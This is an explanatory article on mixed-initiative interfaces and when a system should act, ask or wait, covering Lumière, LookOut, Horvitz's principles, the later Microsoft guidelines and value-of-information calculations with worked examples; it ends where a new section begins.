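# Mixed-initiative interfaces and deciding when a learning system should ask a human

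## What is a mixed-initiative interface, and why was it proposed?

A mixed-initiative interface is software in which either the person or the system may take the next step in a shared task. In a plain spreadsheet the user takes every step, while a thermostat, once set, takes nearly every step itself. In a mixed-initiative program, the division of work can change from one minute to the next. For example, the user types, the program offers to finish a table, and the user corrects two cells and carries on.

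It is hard to know when the program should act on its own. A correct guess about what someone wants saves work, but a wrong one can leave them worse off than no guess, since they have to notice it, undo it and find their place again. The program could ask first, but questions take attention too, and a person who must approve every step may as well do the job by hand. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, worked on this problem through the 1990s, and for a while they argued mainly about whether the person or the program should have the initiative.

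### Direct manipulation against agents

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wanted users to keep control. In 1982 he had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which the user acts through visible controls and the software does not act on its own. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory wanted people to hand some of their work to software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and act on them. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents both positions in excerpts from their public debates in January and March of that year.

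Shneiderman based his argument on what people can spot in a visual display. His FilmFinder program showed 1,500 films as dots, with year on one axis and popularity on the other. Users filtered the films with sliders, the display updated within a tenth of a second, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films remained. He also applied the technique to the records of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by the number of days officials took to settle a treatment plan. Some odd lines in the plot looked like a bug, but clicking on them revealed a group from one county who had all been brought in on the same day for narcotics possession. He argued that nobody could have programmed an agent to look for that. His underlying concern was that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" encourages everyone to blame the machine, whereas people who can predict what a control will do can take responsibility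 for the result.

Maes replied that the world that direct manipulation was designed for was disappearing. Twenty years earlier, trained users knew every file on their machines because they had put it there. By 1997, untrained users were browsing a network that nobody had organised and that changed daily. They had more and more to keep track of, and she argued that overloaded people delegate. One of her laboratory's agents, Kasbah, would sell a second-hand CD for its owner. It would ask $12, accept no less than $9, take up to two months, and hold out on price until near the end. She answered the objection that a good enough interface makes agents unnecessary by saying that she would not fix her own car engine even if the car had a perfect interface for it.

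Both made concessions. Shneiderman granted "half a point", saying that adaptive methods were welcome beneath the surface, as in a car engine that adjusts itself while the pedal stays predictable. Maes said that agents complemented direct manipulation but could not replace it, that the most successful ones were nearly invisible, and that users had to understand an agent and be able to overrule it. An accident at the debate illustrated the need to understand an agent. Alan Wexelblat was taking photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes had cited as a sort of agent. He did not know that it focused only on a narrow area in the centre, and almost all his pictures came out blurred.

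Much of the disagreement arose because Shneiderman and Maes had different cases in mind. As Maes pointed out, Shneiderman designed for professionals working with orderly data, while she designed for casual users of a disorderly Web. She had also chosen tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting a dull web page, did little harm. When asked about cockpits and control rooms, Shneiderman said that operators switch off automation they cannot predict, sometimes just when it would have helped. Both offered demonstrations and analogies, but the transcript contains no measured comparison of the two styles on the same task. Shneiderman ended by pleading for that kind of study.

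### Combining the two

Maes imagined a FilmFinder in which an agent tracked what the user liked and highlighted promising parts of the display. That would have been a mixed-initiative interface, although she did not use the term. Neither debater supplied a method for deciding when the agent should highlight a film, ask about it or do nothing.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research traced the trouble with software agents to specific faults. They guessed badly at people's goals, ignored the drawbacks of acting, acted at poor moments, and gave users too few ways to steer or repair the result. He also criticized using clever inference to patch a bad interface. His twelve principles treat automation and direct manipulation as parts of a single design, and he made the same case in a companion essay, *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*.

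Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, traced the first known use of the term "mixed-initiative" to a teaching program called SCHOLAR. Earlier teaching programs stepped through questions and expected answers that a teacher had entered in advance. Carbonell (1970), in *AI in CAI*, instead gave SCHOLAR a network of facts and concepts, which it used to write its own questions and answer the student's. Either the program or the student could therefore lead the conversation.

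Researchers have never agreed on a definition of mixed initiative. Marti Hearst's introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a 1999 set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, described it as a flexible strategy in which the human and the computer each contribute what they do best at the most appropriate time. Jiang and Arkin's definition for robots is stricter, requiring that the human and the robot each have the authority to take control from the other. Many systems called mixed-initiative don't meet this requirement, because the human can overrule the robot but the robot can't overrule the human.

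James Allen of the University of Rochester, who wrote one of the 1999 essays, distinguished four levels of mixed initiative. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) lists them, and a travel-booking program can illustrate each. In unsolicited reporting, the program reports important events as they happen, such as a cancelled flight. In subdialogue initiation, it starts a short exchange to clear something up, such as which of a city's two airports the user means. In fixed subtask initiation, it takes the lead on a predefined part of the job, such as choosing seats, and then hands the lead back to the user. In negotiated mixed initiative, the highest level, the program and the user work out between them who should lead. Even a program at the lowest two levels, which may never take control of anything, has to judge when to speak.

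### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Horvitz had by then spent several years on a system that made that judgment. The Lumière project began at Microsoft Research in 1993, and its prototype for Excel estimated what a user was trying to do and whether they would welcome help. *The Lumiere Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) described the project as a way to use probability and utility to help software users.

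The team first tested whether human experts could do the job. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine, volunteers worked on spreadsheet tasks while an expert in another room watched a copy of their screen and typed advice. The volunteers believed the advice came from an experimental help system. The experts could work out people's goals, but with difficulty, and they were usually unsure. Bad advice did more harm than the team had expected. Volunteers took it seriously and began to try the features it mentioned, which led the expert to conclude that the guess had been right and send more of the same. With practice, the experts gave less advice, broke it into small steps and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."). Horvitz and colleagues did not report the number of participants or errors, so we can't tell from the study how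 often advice goes wrong.

It also told the team what to look for:

- searching, such as opening menu after menu
- dwelling on one object or passage
- a sudden pause after a burst of activity
- undoing an action, or closing a dialog box as soon as it opened
- doing something the long way round when a shortcut existed

None of these clues is strong evidence alone. A user may pause because they are stuck or because the telephone rang. Lumière therefore combined the clues in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which things make others more likely, with a probability attached to each link. In one fragment, a user who would welcome help is more likely to pause and to have searched through several menus, but distraction also makes a pause more likely. The user's expertise and the difficulty of the task affect whether they need help. Lumière worked backwards from the observed behaviour to estimate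 the probability of each hidden cause. Older clues counted for less, and for some of them the experts set a half-life, measured in the user's subsequent actions.

The prototype covered about 40 problems that Excel users run into. It ranked the likely ones and separately estimated the probability that the user wanted help at that moment. When the estimate passed a threshold, a small window offered advice. In one demonstration, this happened after a user had searched several menus, selected the entire sheet and paused. The user could adjust the threshold with a control like a volume knob. If they ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and closed, and it did not reappear until the most likely topics had changed.

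In January 1997, the month of the first debate, Microsoft shipped a descendant of this system as the Office Assistant in Office 97. The product differed from the prototype in most of the respects that mattered for timing:

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office 97 Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals per application, in shallower models |
| User's skill | Lasting profile of competence | No profile |
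| Actions considered | Patterns over time | A few simple, very recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with recent actions | Analysed without them |
| Help from the inference | Offered unasked above a threshold | Only when the user asked |
| Appearance | Plain window | On-screen character |

According to Horvitz and colleagues, the Assistant inferred users' goals but did not use those inferences, or weigh the benefits of interrupting against the drawbacks, to decide when to offer help. People remember the Assistant, and especially its paperclip, for unwanted offers, and retellings often blame Bayesian guesswork about users' goals. By the researchers' account, Lumière's estimates of whether someone needed help did not trigger those offers. They had an interest in saying so, since the product had left out their mechanism, but their statement is specific and they made it while working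 with the Office division.

The paper does not explain why the Assistant failed. Its acknowledgements mention later studies with users of the Assistant, but the paper reports no results from them. It also reports no trial of the prototype's own automatic help, so it does not show that the complete system would have annoyed people less. It is also slightly unclear how much of the Assistant came from the Lumière prototypes. The paper's abstract calls them the basis for the Assistant, while the version on Horvitz's own page calls them the basis for "components of" it.

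### The basic concepts in one example

Suppose Ana's phone can silence itself. At five to eight on a Friday, it is in a building with a cinema and a restaurant. Ana wants it silent if she is in the cinema, but if she is in the restaurant she wants to hear it ring, because the babysitter may call.

*Probability given evidence* is how likely something is, based on what one has observed. If Ana went to the cinema on seven of the last ten Friday evenings she spent in this building, the phone might estimate the probability that she wants silence at 0.7. A film ticket in her email could raise it to 0.95.

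The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose silencing Ana's phone is worth 10 points to her if she is in the cinema and −20 if she is in the restaurant, while leaving it on is worth −10 in the cinema and 0 in the restaurant. If the probability that she is in the cinema is 0.7, silencing the phone has an expected utility of 7 − 6 = 1 and leaving it on has an expected utility of −7, so the phone should go silent. At a probability of 0.5 the two options have equal expected utility, so 0.5 is the *threshold probability* between them.

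The phone could also ask Ana. If she answered truthfully, it would always do the right thing, for an expected 7 points instead of 1. The difference of 6 is the *value of information*, which is how much an answer is expected to improve the decision. If glancing at the screen loses Ana 2 points, the question has a *net value of information* of 4 and is worth asking. The same glance might lose her 8 points during a difficult conversation, and then the phone should act on its guess. With the ticket, the probability is 0.95 and an answer adds only 1 point, so the phone shouldn't ask even if the glance would lose her only 2.

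Ana's answer can still be useful after that evening. It is a *label*, meaning a human's answer about one example, and it can help train a model that predicts what she wants in other places. In *active learning*, the learner chooses which examples a human should label. The phone might ask about a concert hall it has never been in and skip the office, where she silences it every day.

Suppose the phone also drafts replies to missed calls. Ana would struggle to write down what makes a good reply, but she can say which of two drafts she prefers. Many such comparisons can be used to train a *reward model*, which predicts which outputs people prefer and so can score drafts she has never seen. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, then trains the drafting model to produce replies that score highly. This training uses the reward model's scores in place of Ana's judgments, so if the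 reward model predicts her preferences wrongly, the drafts will reflect that error until somebody collects new judgments from her.

### Three reasons to ask

The system may ask Ana a question to find out what she wants now, to get a label that improves the model, or to get help with a case it cannot handle. These purposes require different calculations and often different people, but they are easy to confuse because each involves asking a person a question.

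When the phone asks whether to go silent tonight, only Ana can answer, and only before the film starts. The value of her answer is how much it improves this one decision. Early in the Lumière project, Horvitz and colleagues experimented with value-of-information calculations for such questions. They noted that a program could simply ask people about their goals, but they built the Excel prototype to watch users and wait for typed queries.

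A question about the concert hall can wait until Ana is on the bus. Her answer may not help her today, and its value depends on how many later decisions the improved model will make and how much better they will be. Someone else can provide some labels. For example, a paid stranger can label which recordings contain speech, and each answer can benefit many users.

A system may also need a person's help with a hard case, even when it has enough information about what the user wants. For example, the phone may be unable to make out a crackling voicemail, and so can't tell whether it is about an emergency Ana would want to hear about. Jiang and Arkin counted recognising when to ask for help, and when to offer it, among the abilities a robot needs in a mixed-initiative team. The person's reply may also serve as a label if the system stores it and learns from it. Otherwise, the system will need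 the same help with the next bad recording.

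## What are Horvitz's twelve principles, and how did LookOut apply them?

Horvitz published his principles together with a working example, LookOut, which his group built on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. Many work emails propose a meeting, and to add it to the calendar, an Outlook user had to find the right button, look for the day, and type in the time and subject. LookOut read each message the user opened, estimated whether they would want the calendar, and could open it with the appointment already filled in.

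### The twelve principles

Horvitz's twelve principles cover whether to help, when to help, how to recover from a wrong guess, and how to keep learning. He numbered the principles but did not group them.

| Governs | Principle | In LookOut |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to help | 1. Automate only what has real value over doing it by hand | Finds the date and fills in the appointment |
| | 2. Allow for uncertainty about the user's goals | Estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule |
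| | 4. Weigh costs, benefits and uncertainty before acting | Chooses between waiting, asking and acting |
| | 5. Ask about important uncertainties, but count the bother of asking | Puts a question by voice or dialog box |
| When to help | 3. Fit the timing to the user's attention | Delays its offer according to the length of the message |
| | 10. Behave as a considerate assistant would | Nods and leaves when the user declines |
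| Recovering from a wrong guess | 6. Make help easy to start and stop | Keeps an icon on screen, and obeys "go away" |
| | 7. Make wrong guesses cheap | Withdraws an offer that the user ignores |
| | 8. Do less when less certain | Shows a whole week if it cannot identify the day |
| | 9. Let the user finish or correct the result | Leaves the appointment open for editing |
| Continuing to learn | 11. Remember recent exchanges so that the user can refer back to them | No example given |
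| | 12. Keep learning by watching the user | Stores messages and reading times |

Principle 1 requires an automated service to improve on what the user could do by hand, so a feature that never makes a mistake can still fail if the manual method takes two clicks. Principle 11 would let a user say "move it to Thursday" about an appointment they had just made.

In *AI as Design Material*, a lecture for interaction design students, Mutlu instead groups the principles under four questions for a designer: whether acting is worth it, whether the system knows enough, whether the timing is right, and whether the user can stay in control. Mutlu places principle 7 under timing, which is reasonable because an offer at a bad moment is one kind of wrong guess.

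### One email, step by step

Suppose a colleague emails Ana on Monday evening to ask, "Could we grab lunch tomorrow and go over the budget?" Ana opens the email at nine on Tuesday morning.

LookOut first estimates the probability that Ana will want to schedule something or check her calendar. It uses a text classifier, which sorts documents by their wording. Horvitz's team explored two kinds and chose a linear support vector machine, which learns a weight for each feature of the text and adds up the weights. They included features chosen for scheduling and trained the first version on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

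The even split could distort the estimates. If only one in ten of Ana's messages is about scheduling, a classifier calibrated on an even mixture will score messages too high, and a message it scores at 0.9 will really have a 0.5 probability of being about scheduling. Horvitz does not mention a correction for this. LookOut's later learning could reduce the error, because the messages it stores as Ana works come in their natural proportions.

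LookOut then does nothing, asks Ana, or goes ahead, depending on the probability and on how good or bad each outcome would be for her. Ana can change the two probability thresholds between these options. She can also keep LookOut in manual mode, where it acts only if she clicks its icon. In that mode, she can have a red check mark appear on the icon whenever LookOut would have acted, and hover over it to see what LookOut would have done. She could check its predictions this way for a few weeks before letting it act on them.

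If the probability falls in the middle range, LookOut asks Ana whether she would like an appointment. In its basic automated mode, it uses a dialog box. In its "social-agent" mode, an animated character appears, asks her aloud, and listens for a reply. Ana can accept by saying "yes", "sure" or "do it". If she says "nah" or "go away", or closes the message, the character nods and disappears.

If Ana doesn't respond, the character waits, then makes an apologetic gesture and leaves. It waits longer if LookOut calculates a higher probability that she wants the service, or if she makes a sound such as "hmmm" or "uh". Horvitz wanted it to act like a courteous butler who notices when someone is too busy to answer.

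Treating silence as a refusal makes sense for scheduling, where a missed offer means a few extra clicks for Ana. In Mutlu's example of fall detection on the Apple Watch, silence is instead a reason to act, since the wearer may be unconscious. The watch asks whether they are OK and calls the emergency services after 60 seconds without a response. To apply principle 7, a designer therefore has to work out which wrong guess about the user's silence is worse.

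If Ana says yes, LookOut looks for a date and time. It counts from the day the colleague sent the message, so it takes "tomorrow" to mean today, Tuesday, and it associates "grab lunch" with the middle of the day. It creates a tentative appointment, reads it out, and leaves it on the screen for her to correct and save. If the colleague had written "some time next week", LookOut would have shown her that week without guessing a day. Horvitz pointed out that even a wrong guess leaves the user in roughly the right part of the calendar, but that only helps if she wanted the calendar open, because otherwise the window is in her way.

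### How long to wait before offering

If the offer appears while Ana is still reading, it distracts her, and if it appears after she has opened the calendar herself, it is useless. To find the right moment, Horvitz's team recorded how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service by hand. People took longer over longer messages, but the delay did not grow in proportion to length. It roughly followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. The general form of such a curve is:

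*wait* = *a* + *b* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*L* − *m*)))

*L* is the length of the message, *a* is roughly the wait for a very short one, and *a* + *b* is the wait the curve approaches for very long ones. The curve is steepest at length *m*, and *k* sets how steep it is. Horvitz printed an example for one user but didn't give the fitted values. It covers messages of up to about 2,500 bytes, or some 400 words, and waits of up to ten seconds. The curve may level off because people skim, or because they stop reading once they have found the date.

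LookOut came with a default timing model and could build a personal one by fitting a series of straight lines to the user's reading times. Users could instead set a fixed delay.

These data show when people who wanted the calendar opened it, but not how much an offer bothers someone who did not want it. The team also did not report whether people accepted offers timed by the curve more often than offers made after a fixed delay, the comparison that would justify the model.

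### What the 1999 paper measured

The timing data are the only measurements of users in the paper. Horvitz did not report an experiment comparing people who used LookOut with people who scheduled by hand, and he gave no figures for the classifier's accuracy, the number of unwanted offers or the time saved. He based the principles on faults he saw in earlier agents and on experience building such systems. They are sensible advice, but he reported no test of whether following them gives better results.

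Wider use might have supplied some evidence, but according to Mutlu, LookOut never shipped. Similar features later appeared in Gmail, Google Calendar and Apple's Siri. LookOut's main public appearance was in a television commercial, where Horvitz says he demonstrated how the system recognised intentions and chose when to step in.

Later designers have seldom made the missing comparison. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) examined 36 systems for exploring data through charts that their makers called mixed-initiative. Few of Horvitz's principles were in common use. Nineteen systems let users refine the results efficiently and 16 added significant value through automation, but the reviewers still listed dialogue to resolve uncertainty and safeguards against badly timed action among the features they expected in future systems.

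Seventeen of the 36 papers relied on interviews with potential users, and only eight compared the mixed-initiative system with a person or a program doing the task alone. The reviewers found evidence that such systems outperform a person working alone, especially on speed. They expect designers will increasingly have to show that the combination also outperforms the AI working alone. LookOut never faced this harder test, because a 1999 program could not have managed Ana's diary without her.

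### The 2019 guidelines

Twenty years later, a Microsoft team that included Horvitz tried to give this kind of advice a stronger basis. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld et al., 2019), the team started with 168 recommendations from industry, public articles and research papers. They sorted these into 35 concepts and discarded any that were too vague to design for (such as "build trust"), too specific to one kind of product, or not specific to AI, which left 20 guidelines. Eleven team members then looked for examples of these in existing products, and the team merged, dropped and split guidelines until it had 18.

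In the main test, 49 people who worked in or studied interface design looked for places where 20 popular products, including music recommenders, voice assistants and navigation apps, followed or broke each guideline. After removing duplicates and misreadings, the team had 313 examples of following a guideline and 277 of breaking one. The team reworded nine guidelines that had caused confusion, and a panel of 11 experts preferred the new wording for eight of them.

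*A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compared guidelines from Microsoft, Google and Apple, and found that only Microsoft's included an account of how they were developed and evaluated. Microsoft's test showed that designers could understand the guidelines and recognise them in products, but it did not measure whether products that followed them served people better.

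Amershi and colleagues counted eight of their 18 guidelines as matching Horvitz's principles. Judging by the wording, these eight cover:

- timing
- social norms
- easy invocation
- easy dismissal
- easy correction
- doing less when in doubt
- remembering recent interactions
- learning from the user's behaviour

Five of the ten additions are about making clear to users what the system can do, how often it makes mistakes, why it did what it did, how their actions will affect it, and when it has changed. Under the other five, designers should show relevant information, avoid reinforcing social biases, update the system cautiously, invite detailed feedback and provide overall settings.

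The team left out principle 4, on weighing costs, benefits and uncertainty, because they wanted guidelines that an evaluator could check by looking at the interface, and this principle has to be applied inside the model. The omission matters for deciding when a system should ask, because the 2019 guidelines recommend scaling back or seeking clarification when the system is in doubt but don't specify how much doubt is enough.

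The same difficulty arose in the test, where one participant said it was hard to judge from outside when a product was uncertain. The timing guideline was also among those that participants most often marked "does not apply", and several explained that their product offered its services only when the user asked. The test therefore provides relatively little evidence about software that takes the initiative.

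Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, tested whether users preferred products that followed the guidelines. In a separate survey for each guideline, participants read descriptions of two fictional products that differed only in whether they followed it, then chose between them. Two of the surveys failed because participants did not see the intended difference. In the other 16, 87% of the 1,043 participants chose the product that followed the guideline.

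The timing survey described an email program that held back notifications when it sensed the user was busy. Of the 68 participants, 81% preferred it to one that showed every message as it arrived, expecting to feel more productive and more in control. Some who disagreed also wanted control, which to them meant seeing messages immediately, and three objected to being monitored. Support was stronger for doing less when in doubt (94%) and for having a button to call up help manually (97%).

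These surveys collected opinions about written descriptions. Nobody in the timing survey missed an urgent message because a program had misjudged how busy they were, and the only warning about errors was a general sentence saying that the product sometimes made mistakes. The alternative was also designed to break the guideline, which made the product that followed it easier to prefer. The surveys show that the guidelines match what people say they want, but people may feel differently after a month with a program that guesses wrong.

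### Revising the principles for language-model assistants

LookOut did one job and could do little harm, whereas an assistant built on a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce language) may write code, send messages and work through a long task across several applications. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats the earlier principles as a strong foundation but argues that they need extending, because these models produce open-ended output, take on social roles and reach very many people.

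*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest revision so far. It derives 14 principles from 106 papers published since 2019. Several of these principles change Horvitz's advice. For example, Horvitz wanted users to be able to start and stop a service easily, while Zhu and colleagues want the person and the agent to renegotiate control as the task and its risks change, with the person always able to override. The results of one study they cite favoured letting the agent lead while introducing goals and the human lead during later revisions.

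*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) builds directly on mixed-initiative work for timing but, unlike that work, makes authority and consent central. This difference matters when an agent can spend money or write to other people. LookOut estimated whether Ana would want an appointment, but an agent could be 95% sure that she wants a flight and still not have permission to buy it.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that agents respond rather than initiate by default, and keep non-urgent interruptions to a minimum because people tolerate them badly. Horvitz set no default because he thought the right choice depended on the probabilities and the stakes. The two positions agree when an unwanted interruption does more harm than a missed offer, and one study in the review found that agents lost less trust by failing to act than by acting wrongly. A fixed default is easier to follow than a calculation,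 but it will sometimes keep an agent quiet when an interruption would have been worthwhile.

Waiting until the user stops before offering help is a possible compromise. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compared help on request with help triggered by inactivity, and found that how help arrives can affect people's experience regardless of its effect on the task. It recommends the inactivity trigger as a practical balance between control and mental effort. Lumière, by contrast, treated a pause as only one of several clues.

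Two of the new principles concern use over months. Horvitz asked for a working memory of recent exchanges, whereas Zhu and colleagues want agents to store a user's goals, values and past actions. They also want designers to prevent unhealthy dependence, which has no counterpart in the 1999 list. LookOut learned from whether people went on to use the calendar. An assistant that learned similarly from how often people used it could not distinguish help that served them well from help they could no longer do without.

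Another new principle conflicts with principle 12. Zhu and colleagues rank consistent behaviour above accuracy, because people can work around errors they can predict but not random ones. As a system keeps learning, the errors its users have learned to expect may change. The 2019 guideline on cautious updating had already addressed part of this problem.

Zhu and colleagues tried out their principles by rating nine agents on a scale from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). ChatGPT had the highest average, at +1.14, and the companion chatbot Character.ai the lowest, at −0.36. Preventing dependence scored worst of all the principles, at −1.22. The three raters had co-written the paper, and they spent about an hour and a half on each agent, which is too short to watch anyone become dependent. The ratings therefore show whether a product had certain features, not how it affected its users. Much of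 the underlying research also predates language models. Zhu and colleagues reply that the principles describe the relationship between a person and an agent, whatever the technology, but they did not test this.

Researchers who build programming assistants have started to run the controlled comparisons that LookOut lacked. *Need Help?* (2024) compared an assistant that volunteered suggestions with one resembling ChatGPT, and varied when the suggestions came and whether the assistant could insert them into the code. Small changes, such as letting the assistant insert code, could significantly alter how programmers worked. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), the same programmers used three versions of an assistant. One responded only to requests, another acted unprompted with no added sign of its presence, and the full version also made its presence visible. This design lets researchers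 separate the effect of taking the initiative from the effect of showing the user that the assistant is doing so.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) moves from single sessions to simulations that cover several days. It tested 23 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it, and found shortcomings in current agents. It also included a study in which 30 participants supported the importance of the test's three objectives. Simulation makes testing many agents over long periods practical, but the results depend on assumptions about how much interruptions bother people, which has to be measured with real people.

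## How can a system choose between acting, asking and doing nothing?

Horvitz's LookOut opens Ana's calendar, asks her or does nothing, depending on which option has the highest expected utility for her. The calculation needs one probability and six utilities. If the system can't ask, it needs four utilities instead of six.

### Acting or waiting

Let G mean that Ana has the goal of scheduling something, and let A mean that LookOut acts. The sign ¬ means "not", so ¬G is the case where she has no such goal. E is the evidence, here the wording of the email, and p(G|E) is the probability of the goal given that evidence, or *p* for short. Horvitz put the utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 but printed no values, so these are only an illustration:

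| | Ana wants the calendar (G) | She does not (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut opens it (A) | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0 |
| LookOut does nothing (¬A) | u(¬A,G) = 0.2 | u(¬A,¬G) = 0.9 |

The worst outcome is opening a window that Ana didn't want. Failing to offer one she did want scores a little higher, because she can still open the calendar herself.

LookOut doesn't know which column applies, so it weights each column by its probability:

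EU(A) = *p* · u(A,G) + (1 − *p*) · u(A,¬G) = *p*

EU(¬A) = *p* · u(¬A,G) + (1 − *p*) · u(¬A,¬G) = 0.9 − 0.7*p*

On a graph with *p* along the bottom, the straight line for acting rises from 0 to 1, and the one for waiting falls from 0.9 to 0.2. They cross where *p* = 0.9 − 0.7*p*, which gives *p* = 0.9/1.7, or about 0.53. This is the threshold probability, *p\**. LookOut should open the calendar when *p* is above the threshold and wait when it is below.

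Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, had already derived the same threshold for medical diagnosis, in a compact form:

*p\** = C / (C + B)

C is the harm of acting when the action is unwanted, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), which is 0.9 here. B is the benefit of acting when it is wanted, u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), which is 0.8. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B, so multiplying every utility by ten does not change it.

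Horvitz expected the utilities to change with circumstances. On a larger screen, an unwanted window covers less of Ana's work. If that raises u(A,¬G) from 0 to 0.4, the threshold falls from 0.53 to 0.38. If instead she is in a hurry and a missed offer becomes as bad as an unwanted window, the threshold falls to 0.47. If she is concentrating on something else, an unwanted window does more harm and the threshold rises.

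### Adding the question

Asking, or dialog (D), adds two more outcomes. Suppose u(D,G) = 0.85, since a question delays something Ana wanted, and u(D,¬G) = 0.7, since declining an offer is less trouble than closing a window. The expected utility of asking is then 0.7 + 0.15*p*, a third line that is nearly flat.

This line crosses the line for waiting where 0.9 − 0.7*p* = 0.7 + 0.15*p*, at about 0.24. It crosses the line for acting where *p* = 0.7 + 0.15*p*, at about 0.82. LookOut should therefore wait below 0.24, ask between 0.24 and 0.82, and act above 0.82. Three emails illustrate the three ranges:

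| Probability that Ana wants the calendar | Wait | Ask | Act | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.715 | 0.10 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.835 | 0.90 | Act |

Now suppose Ana is busy, and the utilities of being asked fall to 0.6 if she wants the calendar and 0.4 if she doesn't. The expected utility of asking becomes 0.4 + 0.2*p*. Waiting is better than asking when *p* is below 0.56, and acting is better than asking when *p* is above 0.5. These ranges overlap, so asking is never the best choice, and LookOut should go back to the single threshold of 0.53.

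The same method works for longer lists of options, such as showing a small hint or preparing a draft. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats Horvitz's rule as one case of a general result. Each option has a line, and the best option at any probability is the one whose line is highest there. The best option can change only where the two highest lines cross. An option whose line is never the highest is never the best choice, as with asking when Ana was busy.

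### What an answer is worth

Most questions have more than two possible answers, and many answers leave some doubt. The general formula for the value of information of a question *q* allows for both:

VOI(*q*) = Σ P(*y*|E) · max EU(*a*|E, *y*) − max EU(*a*|E)

The sum runs over the possible answers *y*, and each maximum is over the available actions *a*. For each answer, the system finds the expected value of the best action given that answer and weights it by the answer's probability. It then subtracts the expected value of the best action it could take without asking. Heckerman and colleagues' rule is to ask the question with the highest net value, VOI(*q*) minus the cost of asking, if that value is positive. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the same rule to language-model agents, which stop asking and commit to an action when no question has a positive net value.

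Horvitz's dialog line is a special case. If asking Ana involved no loss of utility and she always answered correctly, LookOut would act on a yes and wait on a no, for an expected utility of 1 · *p* + 0.9 · (1 − *p*). The dialog line is 0.85 · *p* + 0.7 · (1 − *p*). The difference is the utility lost by asking, which is 0.15 if she wants the calendar and 0.20 if she doesn't. When she is busy, the losses are 0.40 and 0.50.

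If Ana's answer is perfect, the value of information depends on what LookOut would do without it. When *p* is below *p\**, LookOut would wait, so an answer helps only if Ana wants the calendar, and its value is *p* · B. When *p* is above *p\**, LookOut would act, so an answer helps only if she doesn't want the calendar, and its value is (1 − *p*) · C. The value therefore rises until *p* reaches *p\** and then falls, with a peak of 0.42 in the example. Asking Ana when she is busy has an expected loss of 0.45 at that point, so LookOut should never ask her then.

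Subtracting the cost in this way requires both quantities to be on the same scale. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two measures of an answer's value, the expected gain in utility and the most someone should pay for the answer. Heckerman and colleagues used the second measure and assumed that adding a fixed sum to every outcome of a gamble makes the gamble worth that much more. This assumption fails for people who take fewer risks when they are poorer, but it probably does little harm when only a few seconds of attention are at stake.

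### Why uncertainty alone is a poor trigger

Some designers have used a simpler rule, in which the system asks whenever it is unsure. This rule and one based on the value of an answer can lead to opposite decisions, because that value depends on what the system would do with the answer.

Suppose an answer would move LookOut's probability from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8. Both are above 0.53, so if the choice is only between acting and waiting, LookOut will open the calendar either way. Heckerman and colleagues showed that the value of information is zero in such a case. Similarly, LookOut might assign equal probability to noon and one o'clock for the lunch, but if it would open the same calendar page for both, there is no reason to ask before opening it.

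The stakes matter as well. Paek and Horvitz (2003), in *On the Utility of Decision-Theoretic Hidden Subdialog*, compared two questions that a spoken assistant might have to interpret an answer to: whether the user wants to see the next email, and whether they want a clean install of the operating system, which is almost impossible to reverse. Suppose that confirming either one costs the user 2 points:

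| | Next email | Clean install |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if wanted (B) | 1 | 10 |
| Harm if unwanted (C) | 1 | 1,000 |
| Threshold for acting without the option to ask | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Assistant's probability that the user wants it | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| Value of an answer | 0.5 | 5 |
| Best option | Don't ask | Ask |

The assistant shouldn't ask whether the user wants the next email, even though it has no idea. It is 99.5% sure that the user wants the clean install, but it should still ask, because it would have to be more than 99.8% sure to go ahead without asking.

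With two possible goals, uncertainty is greatest at a probability of 0.5, while the value of a perfect answer is greatest at *p\**. These points are almost the same in the LookOut example, so a rule based on uncertainty would work quite well there, which helps explain why such rules are still used. Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, listed minimising entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, among the approximations to value of information that researchers had used. The approximation gets worse as the harm of a wrong action and the benefit of a right one become more unequal.

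Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add another objection to asking questions until uncertainty drops below a set level. Users may correct a mistake without being asked. If the correction takes little effort, the wrong action does less harm, so a question that would have prevented it is less useful.

### Where the utilities come from

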